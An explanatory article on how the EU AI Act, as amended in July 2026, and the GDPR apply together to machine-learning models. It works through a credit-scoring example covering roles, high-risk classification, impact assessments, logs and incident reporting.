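# The EU AI Act's risk-based rules and data protection law for machine-learning models

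## What do the two laws require, and when do both apply to a model?

Two general laws govern machine-learning models in the European Union (EU) when those models use data about people. The *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018 and covers almost every use of information about identifiable people, whatever the technology. The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024 and covers artificial-intelligence systems, with stricter duties for riskier uses. Neither law replaces the other, so a company that builds or uses a model may have to comply with both.

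The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, amended the AI Act from 27 July 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. Guidance published before that month often gives dates and article numbers that are now out of date.

### A model and its data

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a program runs many examples through the function, compares each result with the known answer and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. After training, anyone who has the parameters can run the model on a new input and get an output, such as a score, a label or a piece of text. The model can be shared and used without the training examples.

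For example, a software firm that wants to sell a credit-scoring model obtains records of past borrowers' income, debts, payment history, and whether they repaid. Training fits the model's parameters so that people whose records resemble those of reliable borrowers get high scores. A bank then licenses the model. When someone applies for a loan, a bank employee enters the applicant's details, and the bank uses the resulting score in deciding whether to lend. The model therefore affects both the past borrowers, who supplied the training data, often without knowing it, and the new applicants, whose loans depend partly on their scores.

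### What the GDPR regulates

The GDPR applies to the processing of personal data, which its opening chapter, *General provisions*, defines as "any information relating to an identified or identifiable natural person". Identification may be indirect, through a customer number, a location or some combination of economic and social facts, so deleting the names from the borrowers' records does not take them outside the law. The European Commission explains that encrypted data, and pseudonymised data in which a code replaces the name, remain personal if somebody can use them to re-identify a person, and that true anonymisation must be irreversible. Processing is also a broad term that includes collecting, recording, organising and storing data, so it covers both training on the borrowers' records and scoring an applicant.

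Duties fall mainly on the controller, the body that decides why and how to use personal data. A processor handles the data on a controller's behalf. If the software firm decides to train its own product on borrowers' records, it is the controller for that training. A cloud company that only stores the files on the firm's instructions is a processor. The bank is a controller when it scores its applicants.

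Article 5 sets out the principles that every controller must follow:

- Lawfulness, fairness and transparency: the firm needs a valid ground for using the records, and it must be open with the borrowers about what it does with them.
- Purpose limitation: a body that collected data for one stated purpose may not reuse them for an incompatible one. Lenders gathered these records to manage loans, and the firm wants them for building a product, so it has to deal with this principle before it trains anything.
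- Data minimisation: the firm may use only the data that its purpose requires.
- Accuracy: it must take reasonable steps to correct or erase wrong data.
- Storage limitation: it may not keep data in identifiable form for longer than it needs them.
- Integrity and confidentiality: it must keep the data secure.
- Accountability: it must be able to demonstrate that it complies with all of the above.

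The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has begun to explain what these principles mean for training data. In July 2026 it released a draft of its *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) for consultation. For minimisation, the Board suggests that developers consider synthetic data first, define precise collection criteria and filter out some kinds of data before collecting anything. For accuracy, it recommends reliable sources, timestamps and validation before training. The draft concerns private bodies that copy data from websites, so it doesn't cover a firm that buys loan records, but the same principles apply to that firm.

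Processing personal data is lawful only if it has one of the six legal bases in Article 6 of the GDPR: the person's consent, a contract with the person, a legal obligation, somebody's vital interests, a public task, or legitimate interests. Private companies often rely on legitimate interests when they train models. According to the EDPB, this basis applies only if the controller or a third party pursues a legitimate interest, the processing is necessary for that interest, and the interests or fundamental rights of the people concerned do not outweigh it. Processing special-category data, such as data on health or ethnic origin, requires an exception in addition to a legal basis.

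Data protection duties don't depend on how dangerous the model is. The developer of a harmless recipe recommender still needs a legal basis to train it on customers' purchase histories.

### What the AI Act regulates

Whether the AI Act applies depends on the technology and its use. The amended Act, as set out in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (Osborne Clarke, 2026), describes an AI system as a machine-based system that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The credit score is one such prediction. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system professionally. In the example, the software firm is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The Act covers providers that sell in the EU, wherever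 they are based, and also covers companies outside the EU if the system's output is used in the EU.

The Act has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which developers can build into many products, as is typical of large language models. A credit-scoring model performs one task, so it is not a general-purpose model, and the Act covers it as part of an AI system.

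The Act bases the duties of providers and deployers on risk, which it defines as the probability of harm combined with its severity. Its strictest rules prohibit certain practices. The European Commission's page *AI Act* lists nine, including social scoring, emotion recognition in workplaces and schools, and the untargeted scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. The July 2026 amendment added the ninth, which covers AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of real people without their consent.

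The Act allows high-risk systems, but only under strict duties. A system can be high-risk because of its role in a product that safety law already covers, such as a medical device or a toy (Annex I), or because of a use listed in Annex III, such as recruitment or law enforcement. Annex III also covers systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness or establish their credit score, except those that detect financial fraud (Smuha, *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*, 2025). Detailed rules, with exceptions, determine which systems are high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must run a risk-management system, control the quality of its data, keep technical documentation and logs, inform deployers, allow for human oversight, and make the system accurate, robust and secure.

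Some systems are subject only to transparency duties. A chatbot's provider must make sure that people know they are talking to a machine, and providers of systems that generate synthetic images, audio, video or text must mark the output as artificial. All other systems have no duties specific to their class, and the Commission expects the great majority of AI systems in the EU to fall into this group. Their providers and deployers must still take measures to support AI literacy among their staff, though since July 2026 the Act has stated that they need not guarantee any particular level.

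The Act sets separate duties for providers of general-purpose models, who must draw up technical documentation, comply with EU copyright law and publish a summary of their training content. If a model poses what the Act calls systemic risk, its provider must also evaluate it, test it adversarially and report incidents.

The AI Act does not apply to systems or models developed and put into service solely for scientific research. It also does not apply to research, testing or development before a system reaches the market, except for testing in real-world conditions. The software firm's in-house experiments therefore fall under the GDPR but not the AI Act. But Article 10 requires the provider of a high-risk system to have developed it on data sets that meet quality criteria, so a firm that ignores those criteria during development will find it hard to comply when it wants to sell the system.

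### A product-safety law beside a law of individual rights

Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, describes the AI Act as "a product safety legislation at heart". It treats AI systems as products that their makers must make safe before sale. Fazlioglu (2026), in *EU AI Act*, a comparison for the privacy professionals' association IAPP, also finds "different regulatory logics" in the two laws, with the GDPR directly establishing people's rights over their data.

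The AI Act's duties depend on a system's intended purpose. If the software firm adapted its model to detect financial fraud and sold it only for that, the credit-scoring entry in Annex III would no longer cover it. The firm's GDPR duties would continue because it would still be using personal data. In *Entry into force of the European AI Regulation* (2024), the CNIL, France's data protection authority, contrasts the AI Act's conformity assessment, which an organisation carries out against technical standards, with the GDPR's accountability principle, which relies on internal documentation. An authority can have a product recalled under the AI Act, and can order the controller to change, limit or stop the processing under the GDPR.

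The contrast has limits. Protecting fundamental rights is one of the AI Act's stated aims, and the GDPR also scales some duties to risk, most visibly by requiring a data protection impact assessment before processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk. Fazlioglu therefore describes both laws as risk-based in some form. Still, a product can be safe by the AI Act's standards even if somebody's data was used unlawfully to make it, so the legislators had to decide what happens in that case.

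### Article 2(7): the AI Act leaves the GDPR standing

Under Article 2(7) of the AI Act, as replaced by the Digital Omnibus on AI in July 2026, the Act "shall not affect Regulation (EU) 2016/679", which is the GDPR. Controllers and processors therefore keep all the duties they would have without the AI Act. Data protection law also governs any personal data that somebody handles when using a right or meeting a duty under the AI Act. For example, if the Act requires a provider to keep logs and those logs identify people, the GDPR governs them.

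The same sentence in Article 2(7) begins with two exceptions, "Without prejudice to Articles 4a and 59", under which the AI Act itself permits certain processing. Article 4a allows providers and deployers, exceptionally and under strict conditions, to use special-category data to detect and correct bias. Article 59 allows the reuse of personal data in regulatory sandboxes, supervised programmes in which developers build and test systems of significant public interest. Before July 2026, the clause cited Article 10(5) instead of Article 4a because the bias rule was there. The rule then covered only providers of high-risk systems. In 2024 the CNIL identified a third case where the AI Act takes over from data protection rules, police use of real-time biometric identification in public places. Article 2(7) does not list this case, and it does not affect a commercial credit model.

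Complying with the AI Act therefore does not make the processing of personal data lawful. The legislators confirmed this in the recitals, the numbered explanations that precede an EU law's articles and guide their interpretation. Under Recital 63, a high-risk classification does not in itself mean that the system's use is lawful under other laws, and the Act provides no legal ground for processing personal data unless it specifically says so. Recital 137 makes the same point about the transparency duties. Smuha lists data governance among the provider's duties, but governing data well does not make up for having obtained it unlawfully. If the software firm had no legal basis for training on the borrowers' records, complete AI Act documentation would not give it one. People also keep all their rights under data protection law, and Recital 10 expressly includes those concerning solely automated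 decisions.

Companies have asked for more guidance than these clauses give. In June 2026 the IAPP (2026) reported that the Commission and the EDPB were preparing joint guidelines on how the two laws interact, with a first draft expected soon and a final version possible by the end of the year.

### The timetable after July 2026

The AI Act takes effect in stages. KAN's *AI Regulation published in the EU official journal* (2024), from the German commission for occupational safety and standardisation, describes the original Act's stages that have already passed. The Digital Omnibus on AI sets the later ones.

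| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | General provisions, AI literacy, and the first eight prohibitions |
| 2 August 2025 | General-purpose AI models, governance, and most rules on penalties |
| 2 August 2026 | General date of application, including most transparency duties |
| 2 December 2026 | Ban on AI for non-consensual intimate material and child sexual abuse material; marking of synthetic content by systems on the market before 2 August 2026 |
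| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules for the uses in Annex III, including credit scoring |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk rules for systems in the regulated products of Annex I |

The original dates for the last two rows were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, so the rules were postponed by sixteen months for listed uses and twelve for products. The legislators explained in Recital 40 of the amending law that technical standards and guidance were late, that several of the national authorities meant to supervise the rules did not yet exist, and that keeping the original dates risked a significant rise in costs. A provider that follows the standards is presumed to comply. Without them, each provider has to work out for itself what a sufficiently accurate or robust system is. Data protection authorities accepted the practical reasons for the delay, but *EDPB and EDPS support streamlining AI Act implementation*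 (2026), from Malta's authority, the IDPC, reports their position that simplification must not lower the protection of fundamental rights.

The delay can last longer for systems already in use. Under the amended Article 111, if a high-risk system was on the market before the relevant date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if its design later changes significantly. If the software firm launches its credit-scoring product in mid-2027 and leaves the design alone, neither the firm nor the bank will have to meet the high-risk requirements for it in December 2027. A firm that retrains its model every year on new borrowers would have to judge each time whether the design had changed significantly. High-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

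The GDPR has no such pause, so for now it is the main source of duties for the credit-scoring model. The Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, in a separate data omnibus, but the proposal was still in the legislative process in autumn 2026.

### Three cases

According to the CNIL, only the GDPR applies when a company trains a system on customers' browsing histories to assign them interests for advertising. Technically, the AI Act still covers the system and the company still has its AI-literacy duty, but none of the Act's rules specifically target this use. The GDPR applies in full, including the requirements to have a legal basis and to inform customers. A model developed and used solely for scientific research is a clearer example of the GDPR applying alone, because the AI Act excludes it altogether.

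An AI system that manages a power plant might learn from readings of temperature, pressure and load, none of which relates to a person. The GDPR does not apply to this training data. If the system is a safety component of critical infrastructure, it is high-risk under the AI Act, and its provider will have to meet all the requirements for high-risk systems from December 2027. If the plant's logs recorded which employee overrode an alarm, the GDPR would apply to those records.

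Credit scoring falls under both laws, as does the CNIL's example of a system that sorts job applicants' CVs. The software firm needs a legal basis before it processes the borrowers' records, but the AI Act does not yet apply to its development work. Before putting a new system on the market after 2 December 2027, the firm must also meet the high-risk requirements. The bank then needs its own legal basis for processing each applicant's data and, because the system evaluates creditworthiness, must carry out a fundamental rights impact assessment before first use. If the trained model contains personal data, the GDPR also applies to handing it over. The CNIL's *AI and GDPR* notes that some models are anonymous and fall outside the GDPR, while others, such as large language models, may have memorised data about people.

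## Does "high risk" mean the same thing in both laws?

The two laws use "high risk" differently, although both measure risk by how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. The AI Act sets out in advance which uses of AI are high-risk, and a system keeps that label however well its provider controls the dangers. Under the GDPR, each controller judges whether its own processing is high-risk, and the answer can change with the data, the scale and the safeguards. The same software can therefore be high-risk under one law and not under the other.

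### Sorting systems by use

Article 6 of the AI Act makes a system high-risk by either of two routes. The product route covers an AI system that is a product under one of the safety laws in Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, if that law requires an independent body to check the product before sale. The July 2026 amendment narrowed this route. In the amended text from Osborne Clarke, a system that only assists users, optimises performance or adds convenience, with no bearing on safety, is not a safety component unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

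The other route is Annex III, which covers eight areas: biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, law enforcement, migration and border control, and the administration of justice and democratic processes. Only the uses that the annex names within each area are high-risk. For example, the list includes software that decides who gets into a university but not software that draws up its timetable. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), released for consultation in May, explain how to apply the list. They are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

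Classification depends on the system's intended purpose, which the provider sets out in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. If these documents present a system as suitable for almost any task and do not consistently exclude high-risk uses, the European Commission would treat the system as intended for those uses too. Adding a human reviewer does not change the purpose, so a credit-scoring system is still intended for credit scoring when a bank employee makes the final decision.

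Article 6(3) allows a provider to take a listed system out of the high-risk class if it meets one of four conditions. The draft guidelines give examples of each:

- The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting school applications by the grade applied for.
- It improves the result of work that a person has already finished, for example by flagging contradictions in it.
- It detects patterns in past decisions, such as anomalies in a teacher's grading, and does not replace or influence the earlier assessment without proper human review.
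- It prepares for an assessment, for example by showing an official the relevant legal provisions without evaluating the case.

The provider makes this assessment itself, documents it and registers the system. On the European Commission's reading, nobody has to establish separately whether the system is dangerous. A system that meets one of the conditions is not classed as high-risk, even though it may still pose some risk, so the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly.

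A system listed in Annex III can never use the exemption if it profiles people. The AI Act uses the GDPR's definition of profiling, which is automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone's personal aspects, such as their economic situation, health or reliability. Sorting people by age or height need not be profiling, but predicting whether they will repay a loan is, so the credit scorer is always high-risk. Profiling does not make an unlisted system high-risk, so an online shop can profile its customers for advertising without its system becoming high-risk.

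### Sorting processing by its likely effects

Several duties under the GDPR grow with the risk of the processing, but the law has no list of high-risk systems. Article 24 requires a controller to take measures that suit the nature, scope, context and purposes of its processing, and the likelihood and severity of the risks to people. Article 25 sets the same test for the design of the processing, and Article 32 sets it for security. A bank with millions of payment histories needs stronger protection against intruders than a sports club with a list of phone numbers, but the club still has to protect its list.

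Article 35 adds a threshold. The controller must carry out a data protection impact assessment (DPIA) before it starts any processing that will probably put people's rights and freedoms at high risk, particularly if it uses new technologies. Article 35(3) names three situations in which a DPIA is always necessary:

- systematic and extensive evaluation of people by automated means, including profiling, as the basis for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on them;
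- large-scale processing of special-category data or data on criminal convictions;
- large-scale, systematic monitoring of a publicly accessible area.

Other processing can also count as high-risk. In 2017 the Article 29 Working Party, the EDPB's predecessor, published guidelines (WP248) that the EDPB later endorsed. They give nine criteria: evaluation or scoring; automated decisions with legal or similar effects; systematic monitoring; sensitive or highly personal data; large scale; matching or combining data sets; data about vulnerable people; innovative use of technology; and processing that itself prevents people from exercising a right or using a service or contract. Processing that meets two of these generally needs a DPIA. A controller may decide that meeting one is enough. It may also decide that processing that meets two is not high-risk, but it should then document its reasons.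 Each national data protection authority must also publish a list of the kinds of processing that need a DPIA.

Under the GDPR, the controller assesses whether its processing is high risk and can try to reduce that risk. *Towards An Automated AI Act FRIA Tool That Can Reuse GDPR's DPIA* (2025) describes the usual method. The controller identifies an event such as illegitimate access to the data, traces its causes and consequences for people, and derives a risk level from severity and likelihood. It then plans safeguards and assesses the remaining risk. If that risk is still high, the controller must consult the data protection authority, which can stop the processing. Article 9 of the AI Act also requires the provider of a high-risk AI system to reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level, but the system is still classified as high-risk after the provider does so.

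### How far the lists overlap

*High Risk Categorisations in GDPR vs AI Act*, by Rintamäki, Golpayegani and colleagues, compares the two laws' high-risk categories entry by entry. It collects every condition that triggers a DPIA from the GDPR, the WP248 guidelines and the lists of 30 national authorities (the 27 EU member states plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), using the Commission's machine translation for lists not available in English. Its table has 106 conditions, 93 of which come only from national lists, although the text also gives totals of 94 and 100.

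The national lists vary widely. Poland has 31 of the conditions, while Malta and Sweden have 15 each. Austria, the Czech Republic, Denmark, Germany and Greece list the use of AI as a trigger in its own right, and six countries name creditworthiness assessment. The same tool could need a DPIA in Vienna but not in Stockholm, unless one of the GDPR's own triggers requires one in both.

For each of the 25 entries in Annex III, the researchers then recorded the system's purpose, the data and people involved, any technology that triggers a DPIA, and features such as profiling or legal effects. They found that 23 entries necessarily involve personal data. The exceptions are safety components of critical infrastructure and systems that assist judges. Some entries would need a DPIA only in certain circumstances, so the researchers added 36 variants, such as infrastructure that uses smart meters. Of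 the resulting 61 cases, 21 always need a DPIA, 38 need one under certain conditions and 2 do not.

The shares are less reliable than the finding of broad overlap. Rintamäki and colleagues worked from legal descriptions rather than real systems, and they chose the variants themselves, so a finer or coarser division would give different totals. They also checked only whether Annex III uses need a DPIA, so their counts do not show how much of the processing that needs a DPIA falls outside Annex III, though some clearly does.

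### Four systems under both laws

| System | AI Act | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Credit scorer for loan applicants | High-risk | DPIA required |
| Wellness chatbot that stores health data at scale | Not high-risk | DPIA required |
| Safety component of a water network, no personal data | High-risk | Does not apply |
| Spam filter | Not high-risk | Applies; need for a DPIA depends on scale and content |

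The credit scorer is high-risk under both laws, but for different reasons. Annex III lists creditworthiness assessment because a bad score can prevent people from getting housing, electricity or a loan. The bank needs a DPIA because it evaluates applicants automatically and bases significant decisions on the result. The scoring also meets several of the nine criteria, including large-scale processing and the potential to deny people a service.

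The two laws can differ if the example changes slightly. The European Commission limits the entry to essential services, and its draft excludes leisure and travel loans, premium credit cards and margin trading. A bank that scored applicants only for holiday loans would therefore not be using a high-risk AI system, but it would still need a DPIA because it would be profiling people to accept or refuse them. The entry also excludes systems that only set the price of a loan after another system has assessed the borrower, and systems that score a sole trader using only business data. The GDPR would normally still apply to the sole trader's data because they relate to an identifiable person.

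The chatbot needs a DPIA because it processes health data on a large scale. Sensitive data alone does not make it high-risk under the AI Act, because nothing in Annex III describes a chatbot that discusses sleep, stress or diet. Its provider has few duties under the Act beyond the transparency duty that applies to chatbots. Annex III does cover emotion recognition, which the Act defines as inferring emotions from biometric data. A chatbot that analyses the sound of a user's voice to infer mood may meet this definition, but one that guesses mood from typed messages does not. If the product were a medical device that needed an independent check, it would be high-risk under Annex I.

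The reverse is true of the water network. Annex III covers safety components in the supply of water, and the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* page gives as examples a pressure sensor in a water monitoring system and a system that predicts sewage overflows affecting drinking water. A tool that predicts when a gas pipeline needs maintenance is not high-risk, because the pipeline's existing safety systems work independently of it. Failure of the water component could make thousands of people ill, but the GDPR does not apply because the component handles only pressures and flows. If the operator added smart meters that record each household's consumption, the GDPR would apply to the readings, and Rintamäki and colleagues found that the lists in Hungary, Poland and Romania would require a DPIA.

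Annex III does not mention spam filters, and misfiled mail rarely does serious harm. But a spam filter processes people's correspondence, so whoever runs it needs a legal basis and adequate security. A small firm that filters its own staff's inboxes could reasonably conclude that it does not need a DPIA. A mail service that scans the messages of millions of users meets at least two of the nine DPIA criteria, large scale and highly personal data, and 22 countries list the processing of communication and location data as a trigger for a DPIA.

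### The dispute over risk-based rules

Supporters of the AI Act's approach argue that it concentrates obligations on dangerous uses. According to the European Commission, a closed list of uses spares most systems in the eight areas from unnecessary regulation. The supporters' best example is the spam filter, because making its developer run a risk-management system, keep logs and arrange human oversight would cost a good deal and protect hardly anyone. With a fixed list, a provider also knows before it starts building whether its system will count as high-risk, and has less room for self-serving judgement. A bank that wants to avoid a DPIA has a reason to rate its own processing as harmless, but the provider of a credit scorer cannot argue that its system falls outside Annex III.

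The main objection is that people's rights to privacy and equal treatment should not depend on the risk class of the system that affects them. This objection is weaker for personal data, because the chatbot's users keep all their rights under the GDPR. They have less protection against harms that do not come from the handling of their data. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice to someone in distress, the AI Act's requirements for testing and human oversight do not apply, and a DPIA that deals mainly with stored health records may not cover the advice at all.

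The chatbot example also supports the criticism that fixed lists miss harms. The Act provides for an annual review of Annex III, and Article 7 allows the Commission to add uses without new legislation, but only within the eight existing areas and only where the risk is at least equal to that of the uses already listed. A wellness chatbot does not clearly belong to any of the eight, so adding it would probably take an amendment by the Parliament and the Council. Classification within an area can also be debatable. The Commission does not count a system that forecasts imbalances in the electricity grid as high-risk because it sees no direct link between the system and the harm, although it accepts that a malfunction could affect the grid's stability.

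Before the Act's adoption, Kretschmer, Kretschmer and colleagues (2023), in *The risks of risk-based AI regulation*, criticised the method of working backwards from possible harms. They argued that applying product-safety rules to something as versatile as AI creates great complexity, and preferred to rely on liability. Firms would have to know what data went into their systems and how to retrain them after a breach, and developers and deployers would share responsibility according to where the harm came from. They also considered the draft's demand for complete and error-free data unrealistic. The adopted Article 10 requires such data only "to the best extent possible".

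Liability would cover the chatbot without anyone having to list it. It does less for the other high-risk cases, because compensation comes too late for people who have drunk contaminated water, and a rejected loan applicant seldom knows enough about the model to sue. These two cases are strong reasons for having advance rules, and Kretschmer and colleagues did not propose to do without them entirely.

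Case-by-case assessment, as in the GDPR, can find harms that no list anticipated, but it requires more of the people who do it. *Foundations for Risk Assessment of AI in Protecting Fundamental Rights* (Ferrigno, Rotolo and colleagues, 2025) recommends working through concrete scenarios of use, because the same technology can affect different rights in different settings. It also acknowledges that rights are open to conflicting interpretations and that companies, especially small ones, may not be ready to weigh them. The AI Act has some of the same difficulty. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (2026) points out that the Commission must still assess risk when it updates Annex III, and that providers and deployers must do so when they classify their systems and meet the requirements. Under Annex III, the credit scorer needs risk management, but the software firm still has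 to work out which applicants the model is likely to treat unfairly and how much error is acceptable.

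## Who carries which duty, and does meeting one law help to meet the other?

The AI Act's providers and deployers do not correspond one to one with the GDPR's controllers and processors. A company's role under the AI Act depends on what it does with a system, while its role under the GDPR depends on what it decides about a particular set of personal data. One company can therefore be a controller for one operation and a processor for another.

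### The software firm and the bank, from training to retraining

| Situation | Firm, AI Act | Firm, GDPR | Bank, AI Act | Bank, GDPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm trains the model on records bought from other lenders | Not yet covered | Controller | No role | No role |
| Bank runs the system on its own servers | Provider | No role for applicants' data | Deployer | Controller |
| Firm hosts the system and scores applicants on the bank's instructions | Provider | Processor | Deployer | Controller |
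| Firm retrains its product for all customers, using the bank's records | Provider | Controller | Deployer | Controller for passing on the records |
| Bank makes an unplanned change by retraining, and the change affects compliance | No longer provider of that system | No role for the bank's data | Provider and deployer | Controller |

While the bank uses the system, the firm's GDPR role depends on how it delivers the software. If the bank installs the system itself, the firm never handles applicants' data, although supplying the model could still count as processing if the model contains borrowers' data. If the firm hosts the system, Article 28 of the GDPR requires a contract that fixes what the firm may do with the data. A hosting firm that keeps applicants' details to improve its own product becomes a controller for that use, because the purpose is its own, and it needs its own legal basis.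 The firm is the provider under the AI Act in all of these arrangements.

Some organisations have a role under only one of the laws. A lender that sells its old loan records is a controller for the sale, but the AI Act's list of operators does not include data suppliers. Two organisations can be joint controllers if they decide on purposes and means together, as when a lender and the firm design a scoring model for their shared use. The EDPB, in its draft guidelines on web scraping, calls for a case-by-case analysis of each organisation that helps build a training data set.

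### How a bank becomes a provider

Article 25 of the AI Act makes a deployer, distributor or other third party the provider of a high-risk system in three situations. For the bank, they would be:

- It puts its own name on the credit scorer. The bank and the firm may still agree by contract to divide the duties differently.
- It makes a substantial modification to the scorer, which remains high-risk.
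- It changes the purpose of a system that was not high-risk, for example by using fraud-detection software to decide who gets a loan.

A modification is substantial if the provider did not plan for it in the original conformity assessment and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or changes the intended purpose. Annual retraining that the firm planned and assessed in advance is not a substantial modification. The instructions for use must describe such planned changes, so the bank can look them up. If the bank added customers' spending patterns as a new input, it would probably become the provider, because accuracy and bias could both change.

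The bank would then take on all the provider's duties, including the technical documentation and the conformity assessment. For banks, compliance with financial services law counts as compliance with the rules on quality management, except those on risk management, monitoring after sale and incident reporting. The firm would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would have to help the bank. Under the amended text from Osborne Clarke, this help now includes, where relevant, sufficient technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and targeted access for testing. A supplier does not have to help if it clearly stated that its system must not be changed into a high-risk one. This exception suits the seller of the fraud detector but hardly fits the seller of a credit scorer, because a credit scorer is high-risk from the start.

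The GDPR does not transfer responsibility in this way. The firm remains responsible for its original training even after the bank becomes the provider, and the bank needs a legal basis for retraining on its customers' records.

### Security

Article 15 of the AI Act requires the provider to build a system that resists outsiders who try to change its use, output or performance. It names several attacks on machine learning, including data poisoning (corrupting the training data), adversarial examples (inputs designed to cause a mistake) and attacks on confidentiality. Article 32 of the GDPR calls for controllers and processors to take risk-based measures, including encryption, reliable backups and regular testing.

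The firm can use one threat analysis and one programme of security tests for both articles. The overlap is greatest for attacks on confidentiality. For example, if the firm tests whether an outsider can tell from the scores who was among the past borrowers, it can use the results as evidence under both laws.

The firm and the bank still have separate duties. An applicant may discover that a trivial change of wording on the form raises the score. Article 15 of the AI Act covers that weakness even though nobody's data has leaked, but it does not cover an unencrypted laptop that holds the borrowers' records, or a bank employee who looks up a neighbour's score. Under the GDPR, the bank has to secure its own network and staff, however well the firm has built the product.

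The two laws can conflict over old training data. The firm may want to keep the borrowers' records to investigate a suspected poisoning attack years later. The GDPR's storage limitation principle allows this only for as long as the firm can justify keeping them.

### Records and documentation

Article 11 of the AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to draw up technical documentation before the system goes on the market, so that an authority can check compliance. Under Article 18, the provider must keep this documentation for ten years, along with its quality-management documents and the EU declaration of conformity, in which it declares that the system meets the requirements. Small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form for the technical documentation, and since July 2026 so may slightly larger "small mid-cap" companies.

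The GDPR sets out an accountability principle in Article 5(2), and Article 30 requires a record of the purposes of processing, the people and data involved, recipients, transfers outside the EU, planned deletion dates and security measures.

A single data inventory can supply much of the documentation that the AI Act and the GDPR require. Article 10 of the AI Act requires providers to have suitable practices for tracking the origin of data and, for personal data, the original purpose of collection. The firm needs the same facts to apply the GDPR's purpose limitation rule. The inventory does not show that the use was lawful, so the firm must also record its legal basis and, if it relies on legitimate interests, how it weighed them against the borrowers' interests. The AI Act's technical documentation must also cover design choices and test results, which a record under Article 30 of the GDPR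 does not contain. A bank that is only a deployer does not write technical documentation, but it needs its own Article 30 record for scoring applicants.

The ten-year retention period in Article 18 applies to a list of documents that does not include training data, so the firm cannot use it to justify keeping the borrowers' records for that long. Yet Article 74 gives market surveillance authorities full access to the training, validation and testing data where they need it, without setting how long the provider must keep the data. The firm may be unable to meet such a request if it deletes the records straight after training, but it may breach the GDPR if it keeps them just in case. Thorough descriptions and statistics of the data reduce the problem, because the firm can keep them after deleting the records if they identify nobody.

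### Logs

The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically. Providers and deployers must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. A credit-scoring log usually identifies the applicant, so the GDPR's storage limitation principle also limits how long it can be kept, though it sets no fixed maximum.

The AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs applies unless other EU or national law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. Keeping logs for six months should rarely conflict with data protection law, because a legal duty to keep a log is a good reason for keeping it. Longer periods need their own justification. Financial services law may provide one, since under Article 26 banks must keep these logs with the documentation that such law requires.

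The firm and the bank can meet both laws with one log design and one deletion schedule. The AI Act prescribes specific entries only for remote biometric identification. A credit scorer's logs must help to reveal risks and substantial modifications and to monitor the system's operation. The bank could record the time, the model version, the score and a case number, and leave the applicant's income and debts in the loan file. Under the GDPR, it must also restrict access to the log and, in general, show applicants the entries about them on request.

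A conflict can arise when the bank ends a hosted service. Article 28 of the GDPR requires a processor to delete or return the data, as the controller chooses, unless EU or national law requires the processor to keep them. As provider, the firm must keep the logs under the AI Act. It may therefore hold them for the required period even if the bank asks for immediate deletion, but this duty gives it no right to use them for product development.

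### Incident reports

| | AI Act, Article 73 | GDPR, Article 33 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Serious incident: the system causes death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or an infringement of law that protects fundamental rights | Personal data breach: a security failure leads to loss, alteration, disclosure or unauthorised access |
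| Who reports | Provider | Controller; a processor informs the controller |
| Recipient | Market surveillance authority | Data protection authority |
| Latest time after discovery | 15 days; 10 days for a death; 2 days for a widespread infringement or critical infrastructure | 72 hours, unless a risk to people is unlikely |

A faulty score and a data leak will often have to be reported under different laws. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) includes, as an example of a reportable incident, a credit-scoring system that excludes people because their names come from a certain region or they live in certain neighbourhoods. That case involves no security failure, so the GDPR requires no breach notice. If a thief copies the borrowers' records from a file server, the GDPR requires a notice unless the theft is unlikely to put people at risk, but the AI system has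 not malfunctioned.

The European Commission's draft would require a report of a fundamental-rights infringement only if the interference is significant and on a large scale. One wrongly refused loan would not normally qualify. Article 73 also narrows the duty for providers that already have equivalent reporting duties under other EU law. The draft applies this to financial companies, whose IT incidents fall under the Digital Operational Resilience Act. A bank that had built its own scoring model would therefore report only fundamental-rights infringements, which are the most likely incidents in credit scoring anyway.

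The bank and the firm must inform each other when something goes wrong. If the bank discovers a serious incident, it must immediately inform the firm and then the market surveillance authority. The draft interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the firm does not answer within 24 hours, the bank takes over the firm's reporting duties. If attackers steal applicants' details from the hosted service, the firm must inform the bank without undue delay, and the bank must notify the data protection authority.

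A leak through the model itself could require both reports. If attackers extracted many borrowers' records from the firm's model, the firm would have to notify the data protection authority as controller, and probably the market surveillance authority as provider. The Commission acknowledged the overlap with Article 33 of the GDPR in its draft but left it for later guidance. The firm and the bank can share one procedure that records when somebody discovered the problem, whom it affects and what they did about it, and then use those facts to check whether either law requires a report. Under the GDPR, the controller must also document breaches it does not report, and tell the people affected if the risk to them is high.

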